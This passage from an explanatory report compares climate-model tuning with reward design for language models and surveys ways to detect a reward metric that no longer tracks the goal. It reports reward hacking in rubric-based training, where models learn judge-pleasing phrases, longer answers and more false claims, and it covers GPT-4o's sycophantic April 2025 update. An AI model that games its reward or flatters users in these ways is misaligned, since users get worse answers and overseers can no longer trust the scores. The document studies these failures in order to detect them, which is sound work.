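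#### What happened when the tuning tolerated structural error

Modellers usually deal with structural error by widening the tolerance until some settings survive. In the example with one parameter, suppose they accept errors of up to 0.4 on the first output and 2.2 on the second. The first tolerance allows x between 0.1 and 0.9, and the second allows x of at least 0.8. Only values between 0.8 and 0.9 satisfy both, so the tuning produces a narrow range that excludes the correct value of 0.5. Under a strict tolerance of 0.4 on both outputs, no value would survive, and the modellers would know that the second target was at fault.

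Yang and colleagues saw something similar in CAM6. They widened the acceptance band from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations and relaxed the rule for dropping suspect targets. Nearly every setting now met many of the useful targets, so those targets no longer ruled anything out. A rainfall target for 45°S to 50°S, which the stricter design had dropped, was included again, and it alone confined the size at which ice becomes snow to a narrow, wrong range. As a result, the new runs agreed more closely with one another on the radiation trapped by clouds between about 30°N and 50°N, but were further from the observations.

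This is one experiment, and it changed two settings at once. Yang and colleagues traced the damage to a particular target, which makes their explanation credible, but they caution that tolerating structural error may do less harm in other methods. Their own method treats all remaining targets as equally important, so a faulty one has a lot of influence. It can also miss structural errors smaller than the emulator's uncertainty. They also assumed that the observations were exact, which a real tuning effort could not do.

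### Optimising after the bad settings have gone

Some climate modellers do use optimisation. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, tuned 24 parameters of the ICON atmosphere model by minimising a sum of errors. A metric adds nothing to the sum as long as it lies within the range of the available observations. Outside that range, it adds its distance from the range divided by the range's width. The sum therefore does not reward matching any single observation more closely than the observations match one another, much as a cap removes the reward for pushing a metric further.

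To save computing time, the modellers began with two-day simulations and moved on to a week, a month and finally a year. The error reached zero in the short runs, but in the year-long runs it fell only from 2.42 to 1.77, because the model couldn't produce both enough cloud over the Southeast Pacific and a realistic radiation budget. Zero error in a short run was therefore a poor guide to the error in a longer one.

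Changing the model reduced errors that tuning alone could not. Grundner and colleagues had replaced ICON's formula for cloud cover with an equation learned from detailed simulations. When they tuned the original version by nearly the same procedure, its final error was 3.52, about twice that of the new version. In 20-year simulations, the typical local error in cloud cover was 11.7 percentage points with the old formula and 9.9 with the new one. The default settings had balanced the radiation budget only through compensating errors, because the model absorbed too much sunlight and also lost too much heat to space.

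QuadTune, a tuning program that Larson and colleagues published in 2025, makes such conflicts easier to see. It uses a quadratic formula to approximate how each region's climate responds to the parameters, and the formula is simple enough for modellers to inspect. They can see where a change that improves the simulation of one region worsens that of another, and which biases the parameters can hardly reduce.

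Modellers can also combine history matching with optimisation. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) first narrowed the ranges of ICON's parameters through four waves of history matching, each with 100 parameter sets. It then used the Nelder-Mead search, which Moskovitz and colleagues used to find reward thresholds, to minimise a summed error within those ranges. The sum covered seven measures of clouds and radiation in January and July.

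Sarauer and colleagues tuned two versions of ICON in this way, one with conventional formulas for cloud processes and one with a neural network. Both had an error of 0.14 in January, but in July the error was 0.21 for the conventional version and 0.47 for the neural network version. The network's training data covered only 12 days of simulated weather, in January and February. Sarauer and colleagues suspect that it fits northern winter conditions too closely, although they haven't yet trained one on July data. The total alone would not have shown this weakness, which was visible because they kept the two months separate.

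### Parameters at the edge of their ranges

A parameter that ends up at its limit may be a sign of structural error. In the example with one parameter, x reached its upper limit because the model could not reach the target. Similarly, the two ICON versions have tuned values close to a limit, and the table lists some of them.

| Parameter | Range | Conventional version | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
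| Humidity at which clouds form near the surface | 0.86–0.94 | 0.868 | 0.928 |
| Cloud droplets per cm³, low over land | 100–250 | 177.6 | 246.2 |
| Cloud droplets per cm³, high over land | 20–80 | 21.0 | 55.9 |
| Cloud droplets per cm³, high over sea | 20–90 | 20.2 | 55.4 |

With the neural network, the tuned humidity threshold for cloud formation is near the top of its allowed range. A higher threshold makes clouds rarer, and Sarauer and colleagues think that the tuning partly compensates for excess cloud in this version instead of correcting the processes that cause it. However, the allowed ranges came from history matching on the conventional version, so they may be wrong for the neural network. Three other parameters have tuned values outside their stated ranges in at least one version, so either the search did not enforce those limits or the published tables contain an error.

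A value can also lie at a limit for reasons other than optimisation. Four of NEMO's standard values lie exactly on a limit of the plausible ranges in the study by Williamson and colleagues. One is the dissipation coefficient for turbulence near the surface, which has a standard value and a maximum of 0.7. This doesn't show that an optimiser put the values there, because the ranges came from experts who already knew the standard values. Four of CAM6's default values also lie on limits of the ranges that Yang and colleagues used. Two of these are scaling factors with a default and a maximum of 1, so modellers who stay within the ranges can only weaken the processes being scaled.

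Developers can learn more from where the surviving settings cluster than from where the defaults lie. In NEMO, the surviving settings tended to have high values of the dissipation coefficient and low values of three other parameters in the same formulas. Nearly all the runs were also too warm in the upper 300 metres. Williamson and colleagues take this as a possible sign of a fault in how the model represents the ocean's surface layer, and suggest the pattern could help developers decide which part to improve.

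### The dispute over past warming

Modelling centres disagree about which observations to tune to. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt et al., 2017) reports that the six centres had much in common but differed on whether to explicitly use the historical record of climate change.

Modellers have a reason to tune to the record of past warming, since a model that gets it badly wrong is hard to trust about the future. But a model tuned to reproduce past warming gains little credibility from doing so. Compensating errors make this worse, because a model that warms too much in response to greenhouse gases can still match the past if it also exaggerates the cooling effect of air pollution. Its projections would then be too warm if pollution fell. Past warming can serve as a metric or as a held-out measure, but a model tuned to it needs some other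 test. Schmidt and colleagues want modelling centres to say which targets they used, so that outsiders don't mistake a fit for a successful prediction.

### What carries over to AI systems

The closest counterpart of a climate parameter is a setting that a language model's designers choose, such as a metric's weight, a cap or the strength of the KL penalty, rather than one of the model's internal numbers. There are only a few of these settings, and each trial takes an expensive training run, so history matching could in principle apply to them. The chat assistant has five: three weight ratios, a cap on approval and a KL penalty. At ten runs per setting, a first wave would take 50 training runs, whereas trying every combination of five values per setting would take 3,125. A company could reduce the cost further by training small models first, if it also trained a few large ones to learn how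 the two sizes differ, as Williamson and colleagues did with NEMO's coarse and fine grids.

Moskovitz and colleagues came close to history matching when they took their targets from the highest point of a surface fitted to preliminary runs. History matching would have kept every point that could be as high as that one, given the uncertainty, and tested some of them in new runs. The difference matters most when the surface is flat near its peak, because noise then mostly determines where the peak appears. Designers can still optimise afterwards, as the ICON modellers did, but only among settings that have passed each check separately.

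Keeping metrics separate is easier to adopt because it requires no emulator. For each kind of task, a team can record how far each metric is from its acceptable range, and reject any version of the system that fails two or three of these checks, regardless of its total score. The team should also break down averages, since an assistant that is too cautious about medicine and too permissive about chemistry can have an acceptable average safety rating.

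A setting stuck at its limit is as suspect in AI as in climate modelling. If the best weight for safety is always the highest one in the sweep, the safety metric may be unable to register the improvement the designers want. Similarly, a Lagrange multiplier that never stops rising may mean that the policy can't reach the metric's target. In either case, the designers should question the target, the metric or the training data before allowing a larger weight. A metric at its cap doesn't give the same warning, because a weighted sum normally pushes metrics to their caps.

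The parallel doesn't hold for the policy itself. A language model has billions of parameters, and none of them has a physical meaning from which an expert could derive a plausible range. Ten runs per parameter would mean tens of billions of training runs. A climate model with a few dozen parameters has limited scope to produce good metrics for bad reasons, but this still happens. Reinforcement learning can change a language model's behaviour in far more ways, including ways that exploit a flaw in one metric. Ruling out bad settings before training therefore can't replace checks on what the trained model does.

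Climate modellers also have better measurements than AI developers. Thermometers and satellites measure the same quantities that the model computes, and scientists can often estimate their errors. A climate model may be meant to predict a future that nobody can observe yet, but its metrics rest on physical measurements that don't change when somebody tunes to them. No instrument measures whether an AI system's answer left a user well informed. Expert ratings can replace the observation in the implausibility formula, and the disagreement between experts gives a rough estimate of the observation's error. That estimate leaves out any bias the experts share, so it could be too small, and the formula could then rule out the settings that serve users best.

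## Detecting a metric that has stopped tracking the goal

Experts can rate only a tiny fraction of the outputs that a training run produces, so designers need signs of trouble that are easier to collect. Several come from the training run itself and require no measure of the goal. They can't establish that outputs have become worse, but they help designers use a few hundred expert ratings on the outputs most likely to be bad.

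### Signs in the training log

The simplest check is to log every metric separately, because the chat assistant's total score can rise while its helpfulness falls if approval rises enough. The company should also log the share of answers that fall outside each metric's validated range, because an average can hide them.

Designers can log the score on each criterion in a rubric, which Shan and Shao count as an advantage over a single opaque score. But they warn that updating the criteria along with the policy risks feedback loops and drift in the criteria. A rising score may then mean only that the criteria have become easier. Designers who update a rubric during training should therefore also score each version of the policy with a frozen copy of the original rubric.

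A metric that rises smoothly past its turning point looks like success when it is logged separately. Designers can sometimes catch this by watching metrics that used to move together. Suppose approval and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.6 in the validation data. If tuning halves the spread of approval values, the correlation drops to 0.35 even when the underlying relationship is unchanged, so it is better to fit a line to the validation data, such as helpfulness = 0.4 + 0.5 × approval. Answers with an approval value of 0.7 should then average 0.75 for helpfulness. If they average 0.60 late in training, the relationship has changed, although the company still has to find out which metric is at fault.

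Watching for two metrics to diverge misses faults that both share. If both overrate long answers, they will keep rising together as the answers get longer. The check can also give a false alarm, because two accurate metrics can diverge. For example, cutting padding from an answer raises its brevity score without lowering its completeness score, but once the padding is gone, further cuts remove content, and completeness falls as brevity rises.

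### Length, style and repeated phrases

Tuned models often pick up habits that the judge scores highly, such as a stock closing line. A team can find these habits by comparing high-scoring outputs from early and late in training, then removing a suspect phrase from some answers and rescoring them. ProRubric similarly tested its reward on edited answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these habits by giving an AI judge a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The features were particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, and recorded the rubric score with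 and without the bonus.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus added roughly 0.1 to the average score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. That step ranged from 68 to 478. The model was slowest to exploit features that at first appeared mainly in poor answers, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

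Once exploitation began, it could spread quickly. In one medical run, the share of high-scoring answers with a "feel free" closing rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, but in the instruction-following run with the three-part format, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. A team that reads outputs only every 100 steps could see nothing wrong at one inspection and find that a habit has become dominant by the next.

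Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could find the starting step from an ordinary training log. The log contained the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the size of the bonus. The fixed monitor read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, while the agents could choose what to read and run their own calculations.

| Detector | Runs in which it found exploitation | Total error in the starting step |
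|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| General coding agent using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| General coding agent using one of three Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 |
| Fixed monitor using Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 217 in the three runs |

Giving the fixed monitor the scores as well did not help. It probably did poorly because it never compared one step with another, and a polite closing line looks harmless unless it is compared with earlier steps, where such lines were rare. The purpose-built agent cost about five US cents per run, so this kind of check is affordable.

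The test does not show how often the agents raise false alarms, because all six runs contained exploitation. The agents also read complete logs after training had ended, which is easier than giving a warning during training. An agent can also misidentify the cause even when it locates the start of exploitation closely. In the medical run with self-praise, a version of the purpose-built agent was off by only one step but attributed the exploitation to a formatting template.

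Like the more successful agents, human auditors can identify a suspicious habit, measure how common it is at widely spaced steps, and then read many more outputs from the period in which it spreads. Comparing only the first and last outputs is not enough. An agent that did so in an exploratory run put the habit's start at step 631 instead of 116.

Length is easier to monitor than style, but it is a less specific sign. In one medical run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers became 2.8 times as long while the model's score on an outside benchmark rose by about half. Growing length is a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't show that they are bad. Checks on length and style also miss a model that makes more factual errors while the length and style of its answers stay the same.

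### Disagreement and distance from the data

Disagreement among several reward models trained for the same quality is another sign that a metric has stopped tracking the goal, because the models tend to disagree about outputs unlike those they learned from. Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward for such outputs during training. Designers can also leave the reward unchanged, log the disagreement and compare it with the level in the validation data. Both methods fail if the models share an error, because the models then agree on wrong scores.

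A single reward model can also show how far an output is from its training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used the model's internal features for this. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, e, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. The language model underneath learned to produce e from a vast amount of text, but the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. The score is therefore least reliable when e points in a direction that those data hardly cover. The researchers measure this with

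U = b·√(eᵀ·M⁻¹·e)

where M is a matrix that summarises the features of all answers in the preference data, and b is a constant.

Suppose e has only two entries, and the data contain 100 answers with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). The method adds 1 to each diagonal entry of M to keep the calculation stable, so M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new answer with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10·b, while one with features (0, 1) has 0.71·b, about seven times as much.

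Zhang and colleagues tested this on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As training continued, the uncertainty generally rose along with the gap between the two models' scores. Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap about as well, but disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together were roughly the size of one larger model, tracked it poorly. On the summaries, the smaller models' disagreement was negatively correlated with the gap, so it would have falsely reassured a team relying on it.

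An unfamiliar output may be good, as a new type of molecule may be, so experts should rate some of these outputs before anyone suppresses them. The check also misses faults in familiar outputs. In Wahi's example, a metric overrates the system's most common answer.

### Sudden drops and aberrant policies

Monitoring for gradual change may fail altogether when a more capable system finds a new strategy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared each with the true reward. Under five of the flawed rewards, the more capable policies did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

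In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered those joining, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress. This behaviour could not be seen in results from the smaller networks.

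Most of the flawed rewards still had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even for the policies that exploited them most. So a team that finds such a correlation among its tuned outputs can't conclude that more tuning is safe.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They took a small policy that people had judged acceptable and measured how differently each of 74 other policies acted in the same situations. They scored a detector by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

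| Task | Average distance (Jensen-Shannon) | Average distance (Hellinger) | Range of distances (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed monitored only near the junction | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed rewarded instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

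Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task. The figures are also imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. Like the KL divergence, these distances increase even when a policy changes for the better. Pan and colleagues add that developers could put a good detector into the training objective, but the policy would then learn to evade it. Developers should therefore leave a detector out of the reward if they still need it for monitoring.

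These policies were tiny networks in simple simulations, so they are weak evidence about how often language models change abruptly. They are still a good reason to revalidate every metric when a larger or more capable model replaces the old one, because the old range may no longer apply.

### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

The remaining checks need a measure of the goal, even an imperfect one. A common choice is a stronger AI judge that is not used in training. Yang and colleagues, who developed rubric dropout, evaluated their models every 20 steps on questions from outside the training set. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded each answer. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. A constant gap may only mean that the stronger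 judge is stricter, so a widening gap is the more useful sign.

If the stronger judge uses the same rubric, this check can expose the training judge's errors but not anything missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at the company Scale AI, separates the two faults with two comparisons:

- The researchers gave the training judge and a panel of three stronger judges the same answers and the same rubric. Any difference must come from the judges.
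- They asked the stronger judges to compare the tuned and untuned models, once with the rubric and once without it. Any reversal points to a gap in the rubric.

#### Errors by the training judge

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

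| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before tuning | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The increase matters more than the level. A judge that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria that it rejected at the previous check, so many new credits will be wrong even if the policy exploits nothing, but random mistakes can't easily explain a rise of 26 points. Results on the medical benchmark HealthBench, scored by another judge, support the conclusion. The model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the stronger judge ended at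 0.316.

With the weaker judge, the share of new credits rejected began at about 39% and rose by about 25 points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found sudden changes as model size increased.

Testing the two training judges on ordinary answers would have understated the difference between them. GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B on a 100-point measure of agreement with labels from medical and science experts. During training, however, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected as GPT-OSS-120B did. The comparison is indirect because the experts labelled answers from older models under different rubrics, but it supports testing a judge on outputs from the policy it is training.

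Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Of the 53,447 credits given wrongly, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that implied something the criterion required them to state, and 29% to answers that were merely on a related topic. A more accurate judge can therefore have the same weaknesses as a less accurate one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out the panel having these weaknesses too. On the expert labels, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members.

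#### Gaps in the rubric

The second comparison exposed a fault that a better judge did not fix. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untuned model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
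|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. The study did not include training with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

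The size of the reversal also depends on how the researchers worded the comparison without a rubric. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they are also criteria. A team that uses this check should have experts confirm that they dislike the same answers as the judges.

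#### A sign that needs no other judge

The study also proposes a stopping signal that relies only on the policy. Researchers show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate the probability it assigns to each answer with and without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would write with it.

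In all four runs, this signal closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no sign of when to stop. However, the signal shows only whether the policy is still learning to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until training ended, even though the panel preferred the untuned model when it judged without the rubric. Each setting had only one training run.

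### Auditing the highest-scoring outputs

AI judges can share errors with the metrics they check, so people still have to read some outputs. Sampling from the top-scoring outputs is more efficient than sampling from all of them. Suppose the assistant uses a trick that raises its score in 5% of its answers, and these answers make up half of the top-scoring tenth. A random sample of 100 answers will contain about five examples of the trick, while 100 from the top tenth will contain about 50.

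Suppose the company suspects that its helpfulness metric has stopped tracking the goal. It draws one group of answers from the validated range and another from the highest scores, with a different prompt for each answer, and shuffles them together. Experts rate each answer without knowing its score or group. A rating within 0.2 of the metric's value counts as agreement. The company expects 90% agreement in the validated range and wants to know if agreement among the highest scores has fallen to 75%.

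The number of answers needed from each group is

n = (1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)))² / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 is 0.90, p2 is 0.75, and p is their average, 0.825. The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The two terms in the numerator are about 1.05 and 0.44, and the square of their sum is about 2.24. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives about 100 answers from each group. The same formula gives the numbers for other falls.

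| Fall in agreement | Answers from each group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 90% to 75% | 100 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |

An audit of 200 answers is therefore enough to find a serious failure but not a slight one. If the experts agree with the metric on 91 of 100 answers in the validated range and 78 of 100 among the highest scores, agreement has fallen by 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 23. The company can be fairly confident that the fall is real, but its size is uncertain. The company should also check the direction of the 22 disagreements among the highest scores. If the metric was too high in 20 of them, over-optimisation is a likely cause. If it was too high in 11 and too low in 11, the metric has become noisier but does not systematically overrate these answers.

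The number of answers needed also depends on the starting level of agreement. Experts often disagree with each other, so agreement may be only 80% to begin with, and detecting a 15-point fall from there takes about 138 answers per group. Repeated audits also produce false alarms, with a 64% chance of at least one in 20 independent audits when nothing is wrong. The company can set a stricter threshold, which raises the number needed to about 190 answers per group, or confirm each alarm with a fresh sample.

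Auditors can miss faults as well. A confident, flattering answer may persuade an expert who has no time to check it, so some audits should include fact-checking. The highest-scoring outputs may not contain the harms that the score ignores, so the company should also audit a small random sample of outputs.

### When the held-out measure becomes a target

A held-out measure gradually loses its independence if a team uses it to make decisions. Suppose a team compares 30 equally good versions of a policy by collecting 300 ratings of each, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 0.03 above its true value. That bias is small, but it grows if the team also adjusts the weights or rewrites the rubric whenever the held-out score falls, because the team is then tuning against the held-out measure by hand.

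ProRubric's held-out criteria could reveal the fall in appropriateness partly because they were not used in training. A team can protect its own measure by using it for only a few planned decisions, replacing the prompts regularly, and reserving a second set of prompts and raters for the final check.

Keeping a measure out of training doesn't help if it shares the training judge's preferences. In Wang and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored lower than one trained without it on IFBench, a test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours some of the same habits as the training judge.

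### What to do about each sign

No sign in the table is conclusive alone, so each leads to a further check before any change to the score or the training.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check | Action if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total rises while one metric keeps falling | The weights favour an easier metric | Ask experts whether they accept the trade | Change the weights or the rule for combining metrics |
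| Two metrics no longer have the relationship seen in validation | One has left its validated range, or they now conflict | Have experts rate answers on which the metrics differ most | Cap or retrain the metric that the experts reject |
| A phrase or format spreads among high-scoring outputs | The judge is biased towards it | Remove it from some answers and score them again | Correct the judge and return to a version from before the spread |
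| Reward models disagree more, or outputs move away from the data | The policy is producing unfamiliar outputs | Have experts rate familiar and unfamiliar outputs | Extend the range if the outputs are good; otherwise retrain the metric and limit the tuning |
| The training judge's score rises but a stronger judge's doesn't, with the same rubric | The policy is exploiting the training judge's errors | Read the newly credited criteria | Use a better judge and return to an earlier version |
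| Strong judges prefer the tuned model only when they use the rubric | The rubric omits something important | Ask experts what is wrong with the answers | Add the missing criteria and train again |
| Experts agree less with the metric among the highest scores | The metric has passed its turning point | Audit more outputs near the edge of the range | Lower the cap or stop earlier |
| The held-out score rises but a fresh audit shows no gain | The held-out measure has become a target, or shares the metric's bias | Repeat the audit with new prompts and raters | Replace the held-out measure |

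## Deployed systems whose metrics were reweighted

OpenAI and Facebook each changed the mix of metrics used to optimise a product with hundreds of millions of users. The usual tests gave good results in both cases, but some employees had doubts before or soon after launch. Something went wrong each time, but because both companies changed several things at once, it is harder to tell which weight was responsible.

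### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year before the April update, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the primary reward.

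Adding a metric can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same, because a gain on the new metric can offset a loss on the old ones. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on a primary reward with a weight of 1, so training favours the frank answer. The developers then add an approval reward with a weight of 0.15, on which the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher. This adds only 0.075 to the flattering answer's relative score, so training still favours the frank one. A second new reward with the same weight and the same 0.5 gap would also be harmless alone, but the two together add 0.15, and training then favours the flattering answer. Changes that look beneficial separately can do harm together in this way, although OpenAI hasn't published the numbers that would show whether it happened here.

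OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measurements, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. The A/B test was therefore a poor held-out measure, since the model would be expected to do well on it.

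Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly told testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over a few subjective doubts, and has since called this the wrong decision.

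The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear to OpenAI, though it does not say which was decisive. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

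OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. The company also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the goal than a click, but it is still a proxy and takes longer to measure. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it kept the new reward or what weight the reward now has.

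The two accounts also differ on what changed. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it calls the reward based on those clicks an additional signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, such as to choose training examples, but it does not explain the difference.

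The update may have pushed predicted approval beyond the range where it had been validated. To test this, researchers would need expert ratings of answers at each level of predicted approval, from before and after the update, but OpenAI has published none. A weight that was too high could have caused the same behaviour. The case is much better evidence about testing, because the company's own description shows that a sycophantic model passed the checks meant to stop it.

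### Facebook's feed after 2018

Facebook's weights are public because a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the US authorities and Congress. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo has published, including a series of notes on the ranking metric.

In 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Facebook responded in January 2018 by introducing a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI) to rank the posts in users' feeds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to bring people closer together and improve their well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that the company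 also wanted to stop the fall in engagement.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report from the same year, gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations scored 30 points, but the two reports otherwise agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text, so "you are a complete idiot" would qualify. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

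Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 40 likes and five hearts from other friends, whose interactions count in full, so it earns 65 points. A provocative article gets four likes, six angry faces and ten significant comments, and earns 334. If all the people reacting to the article are strangers to one another, its score falls to 100, which is still higher than the photo's.

Facebook had just over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much the extra feedback would increase posting. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet Facebook weighted a significant comment 30 times as heavily as a like, and a friend's comment only about three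 times as heavily as a stranger's, assuming friends' comments received their full weight.

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited, because the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The research therefore supports the weights for feedback in general, but gives little reason to trust them for arguments in the comments on a divisive article.

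Facebook also tested the metric three times on a subset of users, at different strengths. Such tests can show how users respond to a new feed, but they show less about how publishers will respond, because a publisher has little reason to change its posts while most of its audience still has the old feed.

#### What the company measured and what others saw

Employees wrote in a November 2019 note that the metric had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018. Likes and comments between users had increased, along with daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. Hagey and Horwitz, however, report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and that the change slowed the decline in comments without reversing it. They cite tests from August 2018, so the accounts may differ because of the period or the way Facebook measured time. The employees also noted some early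 exceptions. By April 2018, the emphasis on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries.

Users were less satisfied than one would expect from these figures. Many said in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had declined. Users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, so part of the change worked as intended. But company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new ranking strongly favoured.

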